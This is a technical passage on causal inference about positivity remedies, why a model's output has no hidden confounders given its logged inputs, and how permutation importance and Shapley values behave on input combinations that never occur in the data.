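For η = 0.1 the limit is 2.67/√p. The treated and untreated can therefore differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations on average across the covariates when there are 100 of them, and by at most 0.027 when there are 10,000. The traits in the example above differ by 0.41. So an investigator who adjusts for thousands of such covariates and assumes strict overlap is assuming that the two groups were already almost identical on most of them.

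The limit need not shrink if the covariates are highly correlated, for instance because they reflect a few underlying factors. Strict overlap is also more plausible if the treatment depended on only a few of the recorded covariates. But then adjusting for those few must also be enough for unconfoundedness, and the other covariates add no protection against confounding.

For some covariates, the two assumptions don't conflict. Whether the drug was in stock that day, for example, predicts the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Nobody gets the drug on a day when the hospital has run out, so adjusting for stock violates positivity, and it removes no confounding. Stock is better left out here, even though *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* recommends adjusting for every pre-treatment cause of the treatment or the outcome, which would include it.

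### Remedies that change the question

Bounds keep the original target but give a range of values instead of a single estimate. Most other remedies change the target to one that the data can identify. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, describe this as trading closeness to the original target for identifiability.

Trimming drops everyone whose propensity score is too close to 0 or 1, such as below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the example where every severe patient receives the treatment, this leaves only the mild patients, and the estimate of +0.10 is correct for them. It applies to severe patients only if the effect is the same for everyone. The group that remains depends on the estimated scores and can be hard to describe. D'Amour and colleagues also show that if the covariates predict treatment with 98% accuracy, trimming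 to scores between 0.1 and 0.9 keeps at most 20% of the population.

Overlap weights count each kind of person in proportion to π(x)(1 − π(x)), which is largest at π(x) = 0.5 and falls gradually to zero as π(x) approaches 0 or 1. The severe patients make up half the population, but when only 1% of them are untreated, they receive just 6% of the total weight. Suppose the treatment raises recovery by 10 percentage points among mild patients and lowers it by 30 among severe ones. The average treatment effect is then −0.10, but the overlap-weighted effect is +0.08. A linear regression with a single treatment coefficient would also give +0.08, because least squares weights the two groups in the same way, and its users may mistake that figure for the average treatment effect.

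Another option is to change the intervention and keep the whole population. In the hospital that treats every severe patient, we can compare treating everyone with treating only the severe patients. The recovery rate would be 0.70 under the first policy and 0.65 under the second. We don't need to know how severe patients fare without treatment, because both policies treat them. This comparison may also be more useful to a hospital that would never leave severe patients untreated.

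Stochastic interventions go further and change only the probability of treatment. The positivity requirement becomes weaker: any treatment that could occur under the intervention must also be possible in the observed data, as *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* puts it. Kennedy's incremental interventions meet this requirement automatically. They multiply each person's odds of treatment by a constant δ, so the new probability is

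q(x) = δπ(x) / (δπ(x) + 1 − π(x))

With δ = 1.5, a 50% chance of treatment becomes 60% and a 1% chance becomes about 1.5%. Scores of 0 and 1 don't change, so the method needs no positivity assumption. It also avoids extreme weights. To estimate the mean outcome under the intervention, we weight each person by the new probability of the treatment they received divided by the old one, and with δ = 1.5 no weight exceeds 1.5.

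In the hospital that treats every severe patient, doubling the odds of treatment would raise the treated share of mild patients from 20% to 33%, and overall recovery from 66.0% to 66.7%. The increase in recovery comes entirely from the mild patients. Kennedy acknowledges that incremental effects tend to describe how outcomes vary with the amount of treatment and are less useful for deciding who should receive it.

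The same idea applies to other kinds of treatment. *Effects of projected increases in heat exposure on linguistic development*, a study of two-year-olds, considers only temperature increases that are plausible given its data. In *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) use stochastic interventions on text features because earlier sentences can nearly determine later ones.

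A stochastic intervention can still go far beyond what the data support. In *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how well-being would change if everyone in New Zealand attended a religious service at least monthly. They had 38,477 people who did not attend at the start, but only 2–3% of non-attenders begin in any year. They therefore asked what would happen if each person's probability of not attending were a fifth of its actual value, and found small gains in a few areas, such as meaning and forgiveness. For someone with a 3% chance of attending, this raises the chance to 1 − 0.97/5, or about 81%, which Bulbulia and colleagues warn is not a marginal change. Multiplying the odds of attending by five would have raised the chance only to 13%. The stochastic intervention also reduces the largest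 weights only slightly. A person who attended despite a 3% chance has a weight of 27, compared with 33 under an intervention that makes everyone attend.

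## Why a model's output has no hidden confounders given its inputs

For patients, unconfoundedness is an assumption that the records cannot test. For the effect of a model's inputs on its output, we can prove it. The proof takes one line and has three premises:

- The output is a fixed function of the inputs.
- The records contain every input.
- The intervention changes only the inputs it names.

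A small classifier running on one's own computer satisfies all three. Commercial chatbots and agents can violate any of them.

### The proof

Suppose a lender's model scores loan applicants with the formula Ŷ = f(X₁, X₂) = 2X₁ + 3X₂, where X₁ is 1 for applicants with a degree and X₂ is 1 for applicants who own a home. We want the effect of X₁. Write X_rest for all the other inputs, which here means just X₂. An applicant's potential outcome is the score they would get if we set X₁ to x₁ and left their other inputs alone:

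Ŷ(x₁) = f(x₁, X_rest)

Once we know X_rest, the right-hand side is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything, including X₁. Therefore

Ŷ(x₁) ⟂ X₁ | X_rest

This holds for all values x₁ jointly, so it is full unconfoundedness given the other inputs as covariates. In the example, every homeowner has Ŷ(1) = 5 and Ŷ(0) = 3, with or without a degree. We had to assume that untreated severe patients would have responded to treatment as the treated ones did, but a homeowner without a degree would certainly score the same as one with a degree if we set X₁ to 1, because the score depends only on X₁ and homeownership.

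The inputs can still share hidden causes. Wealthy parents may pay for an applicant's degree and help them buy a home, and the lender has no record of their wealth. But parental wealth affects the score only through the inputs, so adjusting for X₂ blocks the back-door path. *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (2024) uses the same reasoning to define a causal graph for a predictive model. The definition excludes hidden confounders between a feature and the prediction, on the grounds that only the features can cause the prediction. It also excludes arrows from the prediction back to the features.

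Confounding in the training data doesn't affect the proof either. The model may give two points for a degree only because past borrowers with degrees had wealthier parents, in which case the two points shouldn't be treated as the effect of a degree on repayment. But the weights are the same for every applicant, so they cannot confound the comparison between applicants with and without degrees. If the lender replaced the model halfway through the period the records cover, though, the model version would be another input, and the records would have to include it.

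### True features and model inputs

In the real world, a degree may lead to a better-paid job and then to owning a home. Homeownership would then be an effect of the degree, so adjusting for it looks like the mistake of adjusting for a mediator.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, avoid the problem by giving each feature two nodes in the graph. For the degree feature, X̃₁ is whether the applicant really has a degree, and X₁ is the number that goes into the model. Normally the two are equal, because an arrow runs from X̃₁ to X₁. The intervention do(X₁ = 1) removes that arrow and puts a 1 in the degree field. The applicant's actual education, job and home don't change, and neither does the number in the homeownership field.

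No arrow runs from one input to another, so X₁ does not affect any of the other inputs, X_rest. Every back-door path from X₁ to Ŷ starts through the true feature X̃₁ and reaches Ŷ through one of the other inputs, so adjusting for X_rest blocks it. X_rest therefore satisfies the back-door criterion however the true features influence one another.

The average effect follows directly. Let T be the set of inputs that we change, and let X_rest be the remaining ones. Then

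E[Ŷ | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest) | do(X_T = x_T)]

= E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

= Σ f(x_T, x_rest) P(x_rest)

The first line replaces X_T with its new value. The second holds because the intervention doesn't change the distribution of X_rest, and the third is the average written out. The remaining inputs keep their usual correlations with one another and lose only their correlation with X_T. Janzing and colleagues stress that this calculation requires no causal knowledge except that the inputs cause the output.

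A model's inputs cause its output, even when the causal direction in the world is the reverse. For example, a disease causes its symptoms, but in a diagnostic model the recorded symptoms cause the diagnosis.

The result is the adjustment formula with f(x_T, x_rest) in place of the conditional mean. Logged inputs and outputs give that conditional mean only for combinations of x_T and x_rest that occur, but we can compute f for any combination the model can process by running the model on it. To estimate the average, we take a sample of logged inputs, set X_T to x_T in each, run the model and average the outputs.

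Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, instead simplify the graph by assuming that no feature influences another, so that any correlation between features comes from unknown outside causes. They acknowledge that this loses some generality, but adopt it because the real relations are usually unknown. The assumption is unnecessary for effects on Ŷ if we separate the true features from the model's inputs.

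### What an omitted input costs

Now suppose that the lender's records leave out homeownership. The 1,000 applicants and their scores are as follows.

| | Owns a home | Does not own a home |
|---|---|---|
| Has a degree | 375 applicants, score 5 | 125 applicants, score 2 |
| Has no degree | 125 applicants, score 3 | 375 applicants, score 0 |

Applicants with a degree score 4.25 on average and those without one score 0.75, a difference of 3.5 points. The true effect of the degree input is 2 points for every applicant. The other 1.5 points come from homeownership, which adds three points to the score and is 50 percentage points more common among applicants with degrees.

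The two inputs in the table have a correlation of 0.5, and the same bias arises for any pair of standardised inputs (mean 0 and standard deviation 1) with that correlation. Regressing X₂ on X₁ gives a slope of 0.5, so regressing Ŷ on X₁ alone gives a slope of 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. For a correlation of ρ, the slope is 2 + 3ρ. At ρ = −0.8 it is −0.4, which has the wrong sign. If the model gave no points for a degree, the slope at ρ = 0.5 would still be 1.5, so an input the model doesn't use can appear to matter.

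Adding X₂ to the records removes this bias. If we know that the formula is linear, we can recover both coefficients exactly from just three applicants, each from a different cell in the table, because the output contains no noise.

In a commercial chatbot, the missing input is often the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message. A hidden system prompt doesn't bias the estimates if it is the same for every request, because it is then another constant in f, and the estimated effects are those of the model with that prompt. It can bias them if it varies with the visible inputs. Suppose a bank and a games company use the same model, and the bank uses its system prompt to request cautious answers. In logs that combine both companies' traffic but omit the prompts, questions about money receive more cautious answers, even if the topic has no effect.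 The system prompt has the same role here as homeownership in the table.

Many chatbots also search a collection of documents and insert the best match into the model's input. The user's question determines which document the search finds, so the document is an effect of the question, not a confounder. If we treat the search and the model as one system, the log can omit the document, and the estimated effect of the question includes its effect through the document. To estimate the effect of the question with the document held fixed, we need to log the document. If the collection changes during the study, the log must also record which version the search used.

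An investigator may also deliberately leave out inputs that are hard to interpret. An image classifier takes in thousands of pixel values, but people would rather know whether it responds to a feature such as a beak. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) therefore allow for arbitrary unmeasured confounding when they draw a causal graph of such features and a classifier's predictions. Two photos can both show a beak and still differ in other pixels that affect the output, so knowing the interpretable features doesn't make Ŷ(x₁) a constant, and the one-line proof no longer applies.

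### Random outputs and shared batches

A language model usually picks each word at random from the probabilities it has computed, so its output is not a fixed function of the prompt. Writing the random draw as U gives

Ŷ(x₁) = f(x₁, X_rest, U)

When a model samples its output, the potential outcome still varies once we know X_rest, but unconfoundedness holds as long as the sampling randomness U is independent of the inputs. An ordinary random number generator meets that condition, and its randomness makes estimates less precise without biasing them. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, counts as an input, so an operator who raises it for creative requests has to log it.

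Selective logging can break this independence. Suppose a service logs only the answers that users accept, and users can request another attempt. If people who write long prompts are harder to please, they will request more attempts, and the logged answers to long prompts will be luckier samples. Long prompts would then appear to improve the answers even if length had no effect, a bias the service could avoid by logging every attempt.

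Servers usually process requests in batches, and sometimes one request affects the output for another. Batch normalisation layers, for example, rescale each value during training using the average and spread of the current batch. If a layer only subtracted the average, a value of 3 would become 1 when batched with a 1, and −1 when batched with a 5. Deployed models normally use stored averages instead, but a smaller effect can remain because batch size may change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them.

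This is interference, which also occurs with vaccines. A request no longer has a single potential outcome Ŷ(x₁), because its output also depends on the other requests in the batch. Interference can also lead to confounding. If office workers send long requests at the busiest time of day, long requests will tend to be in large batches, and any effect of batch size will look like an effect of length. Processing each request alone removes the interference, while assigning requests to batches at random prevents this confounding but not the interference.

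### When an intervention changes other inputs

The formula for E[Ŷ | do(X_T = x_T)] holds the other inputs at their existing values, which is not always the change an investigator has in mind. *CAFÉ* (2025), which proposes a test of whether a model has "unlearned" something from its training, distinguishes a feature's direct effect on a prediction from its total effect. The direct effect holds the feature's consequences fixed, while the total effect lets everything that depends on the feature respond as well. For the lender, changing only the degree field gives the direct effect, two points. Suppose that earning a degree would lead a third of applicants without a home to buy one. The total effect, averaged over all applicants without a home, would then be 2 + 3 × 1/3 = 3 points.

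Calculating the total effect requires knowledge of the housing market, which we can't get by running the model. The proof shows only that if we know how all the inputs would change, we can calculate how the output would change.

Inputs can also depend on one another through the software that prepares them. If a lender's system calculates the ratio of debt to income from the figures on a form, changing the income on the form changes two inputs to the model. Changing the income after that calculation changes only one input, and the ratio no longer matches the debt and income. Both interventions are legitimate, but their effects may differ, so the estimand has to specify where in the pipeline the change occurs.

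This problem is harder for agents, which run a model repeatedly, with each new input containing the model's earlier outputs and the results of its actions. The proof still applies at each step, so given the full input at that step, the model's potential outputs are independent of how the input came about. But an intervention at the first step changes the first output, which changes the second input, and so on.

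Suppose we want to know whether telling a coding agent to write tests first makes the finished program more likely to work. If the instruction helps, it does so because failing tests appear in the model's later inputs and lead it to correct the code. Those later inputs are mediators, so adjusting for them would hide the benefit. We should instead compare complete runs with and without the instruction.

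Logs of agents can also contain ordinary confounding. Users tend to offer a hint when an agent is stuck, and stuck agents are more likely to fail, so simply comparing runs with and without hints could make hints look harmful. If the log has the full transcript, we can adjust for the state of the work when the hint arrived. But if the agent keeps notes that the log omits, those notes may contain signs of trouble that affect both whether the user steps in and what the model does next. Whether the program finally works also depends on files, websites and other software outside the model, so a complete record of the model's inputs doesn't guarantee unconfoundedness for that outcome.

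### Estimating input effects from logs

Even when unconfoundedness holds, logs may not reveal an effect. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) tries to estimate effects from logs of a model's inputs and outputs. An earlier method needed access to a neural network's weights to translate it into a causal graph. Khademi and Honavar conjectured that a large enough sample of inputs and outputs would give the same effects, and they analysed such samples with the tools statisticians use for observational records of people.

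They took each input in turn as the treatment and the other inputs as covariates. They weighted the records to make the treatment as unrelated as possible to the covariates, much as inverse probability weighting does, and then estimated how the output varied with the treatment in the weighted data. They repeated this with six ways of choosing the weights.

Khademi and Honavar say that unconfoundedness cannot be tested from observational data and suggest remedies for hidden confounders, such as bounds. Those remedies are unnecessary when the records contain every input to a fixed model. For continuous treatments, Khademi and Honavar define positivity as a conditional density that is "non-negative" for all covariates. Every density is non-negative, so this condition excludes nothing. The definition should require a density greater than zero.

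Khademi and Honavar's first test used artificial data with 12 features, only three of which were related to the label. On average, half the cases had the label 1, with those three features clustered around 1, and the other half had the label 0, with the three features clustered around −1. They ran 1,000 such cases through a trained network, and all six methods found effects for the three features with p-values below 0.01.

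The estimated size of those effects varied much more between methods, from 0.62 to 2.53 for the first feature. Near-violations of positivity may explain much of this variation. The standard deviation within each cluster is about 0.2, so when the second and third features are near 1, a value of −1 for the first is about ten standard deviations from its mean. A thousand records will contain no such case, so each method has to extrapolate in its own way.

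Four methods also gave the twelfth feature a p-value of 0.04, below the paper's threshold of 0.05, although the text reports effects for only three features. With nine unrelated features, the chance of at least one p-value below the threshold is about 37% if the tests are independent. But the effect could also be real, since a trained network may give some weight to a feature unrelated to the label. Changing that feature and running the network again would show whether it affects the output.

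The proof doesn't cover a second test, on images of handwritten digits, because the analysis didn't include all the classifier's inputs. The classifier took in 784 pixel values, but the analysis used ten numbers that a separate network had computed to summarize each image. Images with the same ten numbers can differ in their pixels. To check their results, Khademi and Honavar set individual summary numbers to zero and looked at whether the reconstructed image still resembled the digit. This check shows what the numbers contribute to the image, but not how the classifier would respond to the change.

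The third and most revealing test used *Parkinsons Telemonitoring* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2009), a public dataset of 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people with early Parkinson's disease. A network predicted disease severity from age, gender and 16 voice measurements. Two of these, Jitter:RAP and Jitter:DDP, measure how irregular the voice's vibrations are. The table gives the estimated effects of three inputs on the predicted severity.

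| Weighting method | Age | Jitter:RAP | Jitter:DDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate balancing | 16.1 | −2,714 | 2,536 |
| Nonparametric covariate balancing | 15.2 | 23,826 | 2,307 |
| Boosted models | 15.7 | −3,561 | 3,591 |
| Optimisation-based weights | 16.8 | 3,055 | −3,029 |
| Generalised linear models | 15.6 | −4,776 | 4,851 |
| Super learner (a mix of models) | 15.5 | −4,804 | 4,880 |

The estimates for age are close together, but those for RAP run from about −4,800 to +23,800. *Analyzing the effectiveness of vocal features in early telediagnosis of Parkinson's disease* (Sakar, Serbes and Sakar, 2017) reports that RAP in this dataset lies between 0.0003 and 0.0575. The largest estimate, 23,826, makes no sense even on the most charitable reading, as the effect of one full unit of RAP. Moving from the lowest recorded value to the highest would then add more than 1,300 points to the predicted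 severity, but the patients' motor scores on the same rating scale ranged only from 5 to 40.

The definitions of the two measures explain what went wrong. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the lengths of three successive vibrations. Praat's *Voice 2. Jitter*, a manual page for a program that analyses speech, defines RAP by how far each vibration is from the average of itself and its two neighbours. DDP uses the difference between successive differences:

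RAP: |p₂ − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3| = |2p₂ − p₁ − p₃| / 3

DDP: |(p₃ − p₂) − (p₂ − p₁)| = |2p₂ − p₁ − p₃|

Both measures average these amounts over the recording and divide by the average length of a vibration. If three vibrations last 5.0, 5.3 and 5.0 milliseconds, the amount is 0.2 for RAP and 0.6 for DDP. DDP is always three times RAP, according to Praat's *PointProcess* page on DDP. The summary statistics that Sakar and colleagues give for the Parkinson's dataset fit this ratio, with averages of 0.0030 and 0.0090 and maximums of 0.0575 and 0.1726.

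Unconfoundedness holds because the network's output is a fixed function of the 18 inputs, and the records contain all of them. But positivity fails completely, because recordings with the same DDP always have the same RAP, except for rounding differences.

The lender's formula shows how this can produce such large numbers. If X₁ and X₂ were equal for every applicant, the records would fit 2X₁ + 3X₂, 5X₁ and −4,800X₁ + 4,805X₂ equally well. Only the sum of the coefficients, 5, would be identified. The estimates in most rows of the table follow this pattern. With generalised linear models, for example, the effects of RAP and DDP are −4,776 and 4,851, which almost cancel. We would expect this if the two measures had been rescaled to a common range. The software probably returned an answer only because rounding in the data breaks the exact relationship between them.

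Two measures of variation in loudness, Shimmer:APQ3 and Shimmer:DDA, also differ by a factor of three in the summary statistics. The estimated effects of APQ3 range from −1,095 to 5,119.

Khademi and Honavar noticed that the methods sometimes disagreed about the size and even the sign of an effect. They advise trusting an estimate when the methods largely agree and questioning it when they don't. Checking for disagreement is useful here, but agreement gives little reason to trust an estimate. For RAP, two of the methods give almost the same effect, about −4,800, while a third gives +23,826, all with p-values below 0.01.

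Khademi and Honavar also say that their approach suits any model an investigator can probe with chosen inputs. But an investigator who can do that doesn't need the weights. They can set one input to x_T in every record, run the model again and average the outputs, which gives E[f(x_T, X_rest)] directly. Statisticians call this average partial dependence. Khademi and Honavar write that interpreting it causally requires a causal model of the domain. For the effect of an input on Ŷ, though, the computation graph is enough.

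In the Parkinson's network, a researcher could double the RAP input and leave DDP unchanged. The output would show exactly how the network responds to that change, even though no human voice could produce that combination of measurements.

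## What it means to ask about inputs that never occur

An investigator who can query a model doesn't need positivity to identify an input's effect on the output. But the effect is harder to interpret when the query combines input values that never occur together, because the training data don't determine what the output should be. In the Parkinson's network, the output for a doubled RAP and an unchanged DDP is a fact about the network, but no patient can have those values, so the prediction can't be right or wrong.

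When inputs are continuous, almost no new input exactly matches one in the data. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* therefore treats even prediction between neighbouring data points as a kind of extrapolation, and looks for places with too little data nearby. Problems arise with inputs far from any data, including those outside the support.

### Two models that agree on all the data

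Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability. One model computes f = x₁ and another computes g = x₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | How often it occurs | f = x₁ | g = x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Half the time | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Half the time | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | Never | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Never | 0 | 1 |

Logs of the two models would look the same however long we kept them, but we can distinguish the models by running both on (1, 0). Whether the difference matters depends on how we plan to use them. If x₁ and x₂ stay equal, f and g are interchangeable. But if x₂ comes from a sensor that might get stuck at 0, f will keep working when the sensor fails, while g will fail too.

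### Partial dependence and permutation importance

The partial dependence of f on x₁ (the average output with x₁ set to the same value in every record) rises from 0 to 1, and its partial dependence on x₂ is flat at ½. For g, the reverse is true. To calculate the partial dependence at x₁ = 1, we change every (0, 0) record to (1, 0), so half of the outputs in the average come from an input that never occurs.

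Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. We shuffle one column of the data, so that each record gets its value from a randomly chosen record, and see how much the error grows:

PI_j = average loss with column j shuffled − average loss on the original data

Suppose the correct answer is the common value of x₁ and x₂, and the loss is the squared error. Neither model makes errors on the original data. After we shuffle x₁, it differs from x₂ in about half the records. In those records f is wrong by 1, so x₁ has an importance of ½ in f, and x₂ has an importance of 0. In g these values are reversed.

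The model 101x₁ − 100x₂ is also right for every input that occurs. But shuffling x₁ now causes errors of 101 in half the records, so the importance of x₁ is about 5,100.

Real features often constrain each other in this way. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a case from gamma-ray astronomy in which one feature, density, is calculated from an image's size, width and length. Shuffling any of the four produces records whose density doesn't match their size, width and length.

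### How models behave far from their training data

To see how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known formula with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ + 0X₆ + 0.5X₇ + 0.8X₈ + 1.2X₉ + 1.5X₁₀ + noise

Hooker and Mentch trained linear regressions, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks on 2,000 observations at a time. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. They then set the correlation between X₁ and X₂ to 0.9 without changing the formula. The linear regressions still gave the correct ranking, but the random forests and neural networks ranked X₁ and X₂ above X₃, X₄ and X₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above X₉, which has a larger one. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak,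 but some of the error remained under strong correlation even with 5,000 observations.

A simpler simulation shows where the error comes from. Y is X₁ plus noise, X₂ has no effect, and the two features are again strongly correlated, so the data lie close to a diagonal line. A decision tree divides the space into rectangles and predicts the average training outcome in each one. An input with a high X₁ and a low X₂ falls in an empty corner, so its rectangle must extend to the diagonal to contain any data. Depending on the tree, those data may come from the high or low end of the diagonal. The forest's output therefore depends on both features in the corners. Shuffling X₂ moves many records into the corners, which makes X₂ look important.

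Neural networks behaved differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from the same process, the networks' outputs varied much more in the empty corners than near the diagonal. An explanation that relies on outputs in the corners may therefore change if someone retrains the network.

Permutation importance describes the forest accurately, since the forest's output in the corners does depend on X₂. But a high importance does not imply that X₂ helps to predict Y, or that the forest relies much on X₂ for the inputs it normally receives.

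*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-feature experiment with different software. Shuffling again inflated the importance of X₁ and X₂ in random forests, but in neural networks the importances stayed close to their values for independent features. So even models of the same type, trained on data from the same formula, can behave differently on inputs outside the training data.

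Borgonovo and colleagues also studied a dataset of 506 records on Boston house prices. A linear regression that included products of pairs of features explained 92% of the variance in test data. In this model, the share of land zoned for large plots had a permutation importance of about 220. Prices have a variance of only about 84, so shuffling the feature made the model do far worse than predicting the average price for every house. Losing the information in one feature cannot explain an error that large. When they shuffled the feature in a way that kept the combinations realistic, its importance fell to 0.72.

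The random forest was much less affected. One likely reason is that a forest averages recorded prices, so its predictions stay within the recorded range, whereas a product of two features can become very large when the combination is unusual.

*TRIP* (2025) proposes a way to detect the problem. Before training, the investigator adds a feature of random numbers that is independent of everything else, so shuffling it creates no unrealistic combinations. If shuffling a real feature moves records significantly further from the data than shuffling the random one does, the real feature's importance score is suspect.

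Positivity is also required when the target is the real outcome Y instead of the model's output Ŷ. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, define permutation importance for the true conditional mean of Y and show that it is an average of squared treatment effects if unconfoundedness and positivity hold. A trained model only estimates that conditional mean, and the estimated importance is biased when features are highly correlated, because the model must extrapolate.

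### The cost of staying close to the data

The realistic shuffle that Borgonovo and colleagues used, a form of conditional permutation, replaces each value with one that is plausible given the record's other features. They first convert every feature to a normal distribution. Then they predict the feature being shuffled from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions. Finally, they reverse the conversion, which keeps the new values within the recorded range.

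Conditional permutation can make an important feature look unimportant. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the only plausible value for x₁ is the one it already has, so the shuffle changes nothing. Both features then have an importance of 0 in both models, although f depends entirely on x₁ and g entirely on x₂.

The ten-feature formula shows a milder version. In a linear model, the ordinary permutation importance of a feature with coefficient β is 2β² times the feature's variance. For X₁ this is 2 × 1/12 = 0.167. Conditional permutation uses only the variance that remains once the other features are known. Borgonovo and colleagues put the result for X₁ at 0.033 when the correlation is 0.9. That is less than the 0.042 that the formula gives for X₇, whose coefficient is half as large.

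*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) calls this an underestimate. Hooker and Mentch say we should expect it, because X₂ contains most of the information in X₁. They got the same ranking when they removed each feature, retrained the model and measured the loss of accuracy. Someone deciding whether to stop collecting X₁ would want this lower figure, but it's a poor guide to how strongly the existing model responds to X₁.

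### Shapley values

Permutation importance describes a model's performance over a whole dataset. People often want to explain a single output, such as why one applicant's score is so far above the average. Shapley values give each feature a share of the difference between that output and the average output. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members.

Let v(S) be the expected output when we know only the features in the set S. We reveal the features one at a time, note how much each one changes v, and average over all possible orders. With M features, the credit for feature j is

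φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out j. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features, the formula for x₁ reduces to

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

A model can't usually run with some of its inputs missing, so we have to decide how to fill in the unknown features. The two main choices are

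marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Marginal averaging takes the values of the unknown features from all records, while conditional averaging takes them only from records that match the known values. Marginal averaging gives the average under the intervention do(X_S = x_S). According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two methods give the same result only when the features are mutually independent.

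Both f and g return 1 on the input (1, 1). The average output is ½, which leaves ½ to divide between the features.

| | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, marginal | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| g, marginal | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| f, conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| g, conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

For f, the two methods differ only in v({2}), the expected output when we know that x₂ = 1. Marginal averaging takes x₁ from all records, so it is 0 half the time, and the average of f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1 is ½. Conditional averaging uses only the records with x₂ = 1. In all of them x₁ is also 1, so the average is 1. The credits for x₁ are therefore

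marginal: ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = ½

conditional: ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

The conditional calculation uses only inputs that occur, so logs are enough to identify its credits of ¼ and ¼. The marginal credits depend on the outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. Positivity therefore fails, and logs alone are not enough to tell whether x₁ should get ½ or 0. Anyone who can query the model can calculate either version.

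Marginal credits can also be far larger than the prediction they explain. For the model 101x₁ − 100x₂, which also returns 1 at (1, 1), the credits are 50.5 for x₁ and −50 for x₂. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues found that the property-tax rate had a marginal Shapley value of 448 for a house with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars). The calculation included an artificial input with a predicted price of about −1,000, or minus a million dollars. A model's behaviour outside the data can thus make such explanations misleading about the inputs it actually receives.

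### The dispute over marginal and conditional averaging

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now the best-known method for explaining outputs with Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only credits with three desirable properties. Two of these are that the credits add up to the output (counting the average output as a starting amount), and that a feature's credit doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the proof assumes v is already defined, so it doesn't determine how to fill in unknown features. They defined v by conditional averaging. Because this is hard to compute, they suggested marginal averaging as an approximation that assumes independent features.

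Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is itself the right definition. Their example is the model f with two identical features, where conditional averaging gives x₂ a credit of ¼ even though changing x₂ cannot affect f. They worried that other researchers would make SHAP worse by trying to approximate the conditional average more closely.

They also ran experiments with linear models, defining the correct credit for a feature as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal averaging came much closer to this standard than conditional averaging did. However, for a linear model this standard is the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments couldn't have favoured conditional averaging. The case for marginal averaging therefore depends on the argument from interventions, which is sufficient for questions about what an input does to the output.

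In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional averaging. (The data manifold is roughly the region where realistic inputs lie.) They object that marginal averaging tests a model on kinds of inputs it was not trained to handle, where its behaviour may be erratic. Another advantage, in their view, is that conditional averaging gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on the data, such as f and g.

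On this view, a feature gets credit for the information it carries. Frye and colleagues tested this with a random forest that predicted whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results matched the conditional Shapley values of the original forest, averaged over the data.

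Their strongest evidence against marginal averaging comes from outlier detection. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, the features were either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to identify these outliers with 100% accuracy, and a good explanation should give the most credit to the five mismatched features. With marginal averaging, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the data had very little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional averaging failed far less often. Marginal averaging mixes features from different records, which turned normal points into artificial outliers and distorted the averages.

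This failure comes from averaging over inputs that combine many features from one record with many from another, and it doesn't show that interventions are the wrong tool. Small interventions on the outlier itself would probably pick out the right features, because changing one of the five mismatched features to agree with the rest should make the outlier look more normal, while changing one of the other 15 should make it look stranger.

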